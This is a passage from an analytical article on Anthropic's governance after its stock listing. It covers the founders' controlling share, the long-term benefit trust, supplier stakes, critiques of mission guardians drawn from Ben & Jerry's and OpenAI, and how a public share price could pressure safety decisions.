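The Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, each departure concentrates control further. If a majority of the remaining members still decides, three could decide when five are left, and two when three are left. Two people could therefore cast 50.1% of the general votes at Anthropic, a company worth over $1 trillion.

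The trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, because it would still elect most of the board and its old counterweight would no longer exist. The trustees choose their own successors, so a small group with no financial stake would then hold this power indefinitely.

### What Amazon, Google and the other suppliers own

Seven of Anthropic's suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares at the offering price, in a private sale alongside the public one. capefearadvisors lists them, citing the final prospectus. Google and the chip company Nvidia each committed $10 billion, and Nvidia's competitor AMD committed $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron committed $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC committed $500 million.

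Together, these investments buy only 2.37% of Anthropic. For some of these companies, the stake is also tiny compared with their sales to Anthropic. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion for computing by June 2033. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Microsoft $100 million on its new shares, while a cancelled contract could cost it hundreds of times as much in sales. Microsoft will presumably continue to see Anthropic mainly as a customer.

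Google fully exercised its option to buy shares in the offering. Anthropic therefore gets $10 billion without having to meet a revenue target, and no more than $10 billion of Google's later payments should still depend on one. Google owns 13.4% of the company after the purchase, below its contractual limit of 14.99%.

Amazon's agreement caps its ownership at 12%, which its holding of 14.6% of the outstanding shares, as reported in the final prospectus, appears to exceed. The cap limits how many of Amazon's loans can convert into shares at any one time. Amazon has the right to convert them into 1.84 billion shares, but it received only 293 million at the offering. The loans for the other 1.55 billion can convert only when there is room under the cap. Otherwise, Anthropic must repay them when they fall due. Amazon chose not to waive the limit.

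The most likely explanation is that the two percentages use different totals. Amazon's 1.936 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding, but would be 12% of 16.1 billion. Anthropic has promised many more shares through staff awards and Amazon's loans, and capefearadvisors counts 18.1 billion in total when it includes everything Anthropic might issue. If the cap counts some of those promised shares, Amazon could hold 14.6% of the outstanding shares without exceeding it. If all the loans had converted, Amazon would own 23.6%.

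Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and most or all of their stock has no general voting rights. If they sell their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally become Class A shares and gain a vote. This would not threaten the founders' control, because Class A as a whole can never have more than 49.9% of the vote.

The listing may also set a deadline for Amazon's remaining investment. According to an Amazon filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the last $15 billion Amazon has offered Anthropic "will expire 30 months after a liquidity event". If the listing counts as such an event, Anthropic has until May 2029 to meet the capacity milestones and draw the money.

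### What Anthropic told shareholders about safety and profit

Anthropic told buyers on the cover of the October filing that its directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests, but it did not promise that safety would come first. In the risk factors section, it warned that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg reports that the company also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

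These warnings help the directors if they later delay a model. An investor who bought at $83 after reading them would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had promised to maximise profit. But the warnings are weaker than OpenAI's statement to investors, under its old capped-profit structure, that its duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and its "willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wanted to sound like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals didn't, but would take other steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry did. He also describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Shareholders have therefore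 paid for a plan that may be among the most dangerous things Anthropic does. They could fairly complain if Anthropic dropped it, but they couldn't vote the directors out for doing so.

### Directors who guard a mission

Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard, argue that the people guarding a company's mission may go too far in pursuing it. They agree that these people can also give in to investors, which is the usual worry among critics of structures like Anthropic's. They study companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The guardians do not answer to the investors, and nobody can tie their pay to success because benefiting humanity is too vague a target.

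Fried and Reiter found only three such companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They excluded Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have a mission but no outside investors. They also excluded Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, because the charitable bodies that control them want much the same things as their investors.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board on which nine of the eleven directors chose one another and their successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations, while the independent directors looked after the social mission and the brand. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the independent directors objected to a plan to close a Vermont factory, and they say Unilever dropped it.

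In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its directors opposed sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and Israeli law did not let Zinger stop selling only there. Several US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream, including in the disputed territories, where the directors had wanted sales to end.

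The dispute continued until Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new owner introduced a term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct. Some of the former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt both investors and their own cause. They find the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. In their view, investors nearly lost everything, and OpenAI may have become less safe because Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom they count among its more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies.

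The Ben & Jerry's case is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but weaker evidence of how much they cost investors. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then. Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

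The OpenAI case is more ambiguous. Investors had a terrible few days, but the company, which they valued at about $86 billion in 2023, was worth $852 billion by May 2026. The guardians also lost to employees and an investor within a week, which makes them a strange example of guardians with too much power. I think the case supports the usual worry about weak guardians at least as well as it supports Fried and Reiter's. They also have only two examples of companies whose investors could not remove the guardians, which is very little to generalise from.

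Their advice about the long run is harder to dismiss. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the quiet directors' successors to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation's current directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board, will probably not "do anything crazy" soon, but that they are hardly more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. A structure has to work with successors "who are not as congenial". The same applies to Anthropic's trustees, and to the last two or three founders who might control the Class F share.

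### Whether the trust is too strong or too weak

In May 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the founders' share, Fried and Reiter thought its investors faced much less risk than OpenAI's, mainly because a large majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this power a "kill switch" and expected the threat of it to keep the trust's directors reasonable. They did not expect investors to use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because of the public criticism that would follow.

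Fried and Reiter also noticed that the founders could obstruct the kill switch, but assumed that a listing would dilute the founders' votes and make this harder. Anthropic instead gave the founders a majority of general votes that issuing new shares cannot reduce. If changing the trust now requires the agreement of the founders and employees, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch by themselves. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, this would leave those investors more exposed to a trust that sacrifices too much profit.

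Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more when Anthropic next needs money. Each founder's stake was also worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so the founders would notice if the trust's directors were ruining the company. Each would still have about $4 billion after they give away 80%.

The opposite criticism is more worrying for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and employees defeated its directors by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of founders and employees would apparently have a legal vote. If Alder, the imaginary developer with the dangerous model, had this structure, the trust's directors could postpone the launch for three months. But founders who wanted to launch could ask employees to help change the trust, and the directors would know this when deciding.

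Anthropic's founders and employees would probably use this power more carefully than most. The founders wrote the trust into their first investment documents when they could have kept control. During the dispute with the Pentagon, some investors thought employees would have rebelled if Dario Amodei had given in. The employees' vote also protects the trust against the founders, which a founder veto would not do. Still, this arrangement makes safety depend on the people who build the models and own a good deal of the stock, when an outside body was supposed to check them.

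The trust also has limited powers. It cannot veto releases, and the charter that Fried and Reiter examined entitled it to only five days' notice of certain major transactions. Its official purposes include shareholders' financial interests, so the trustees are never obliged to put safety first, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in safety decisions.

Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members in October were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who also advises the government on national security. One seat was empty. These are capable people, but the trust's main power is choosing directors, who will need to understand a failed safety test.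 Its first members included an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who left in 2024.

### What a daily share price changes

The offering makes it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company issued 956 million of the shares and the founders sold the other 24 million. The proceeds from the company's shares and the suppliers' $26 billion should together bring Anthropic about $105 billion after fees, much more than the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026. The banks that managed the sale also have 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares from Anthropic at $83, which would add about $12 billion if they bought them all.

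But the share price now shows how investors react to every delay. Suppose Anthropic postponed a model for three months and lost $3 billion in profit. That is 23 cents for each of the roughly 13.2 billion outstanding shares, or 0.3% of the offering price. If traders took the delay as a sign of deeper trouble and the share price fell by 5%, shareholders would lose about $55 billion on paper in a day. Managers would see that loss immediately, but nobody could measure the harm from any accident the delay had prevented.

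Employees would see it too. Excluding Amazon's loans, capefearadvisors' count of promised shares comes to about 3.4 billion, worth $280 billion at $83 each. These include options and unvested stock for staff, shares to match staff donations, and shares that Anthropic owes for companies it has bought. A 5% fall in the share price would cut their value by roughly $14 billion, and many of those losing money would be the employees whose votes could help the founders overrule the trust. The listing could also make some employees more independent, because a safety researcher who can sell shares on an open market can afford to resign over a bad decision.

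Anthropic must also publish its results every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them, which could help safety. If Anthropic told investors that a model had passed its tests and concealed a failure, those who overpaid for shares could claim damages. However, US securities law does not require a company to publish everything investors want to know, so Anthropic could often keep quiet about a problem with an unreleased model. Its lawyers may also want its regular risk reports to be vaguer, since each sentence could become evidence.

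Investors can also sue over decisions that favour a mission. After Ben & Jerry's announcement, shareholders accused Unilever of hiding the risks of the dispute with the independent directors. A court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that Unilever meant to deceive them. Anthropic has warned its shareholders about its structure in much more detail, so a similar suit should be even harder to win.

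The listing also makes it easier to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because an investor can meet Delaware's $2 million threshold with about 24,100 shares at $83 each. Investors who care about safety could sue, as could those who think Anthropic delays too much, but neither group is likely to win against informed and disinterested directors.

Nasdaq's rules add less oversight at Anthropic than at most companies. The founders hold so many votes that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", and such companies may opt out of some requirements for independent directors.

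### OpenAI's plans to list

Anthropic and OpenAI began preparing to list at almost the same time. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to AllMind, OpenAI said a week later that it had recently done the same, but that it had not decided on the timing and "it may be a while". Anthropic published its filing in October, and its shares began trading 24 days later. By mid-November OpenAI had still not published a prospectus.

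OpenAI's draft is still confidential, so the public cannot yet see which shares it plans to sell or whether it wants to change the OpenAI Foundation's rights. OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation its power to appoint directors, is easy to confuse with Anthropic's Class N stock, which carries no general votes.

| | Anthropic after its listing | OpenAI before any listing |
|---|---|---|
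| Who chooses most directors | A trust with no financial stake | A foundation with about 26% of the shares |
| Who chooses the others | The founders | The same foundation |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | Profit, the public purpose and the people affected | Only the mission |
| Who can weaken the guardians' powers | Reportedly the founders and employees together | The Foundation's own board, after notice to California |

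The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers over OpenAI than Anthropic's trustees have over Anthropic, and an OpenAI listing would not have to change that. But a listing would give the Foundation a new distraction, because its wealth would rise and fall daily with the share price, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

A listing could also affect the right of OpenAI's shareholders other than the Foundation to remove directors. Fried and Reiter report that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, or about 36% of the shares the Foundation does not own, so if each share carries one vote, Microsoft can block such a removal alone. It would lose that power if OpenAI issued new shares equal to more than about 6.5% of the enlarged company and Microsoft bought none. Other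 investors could then remove directors more easily, but they would gain little because the Foundation could immediately appoint replacements of its choice.
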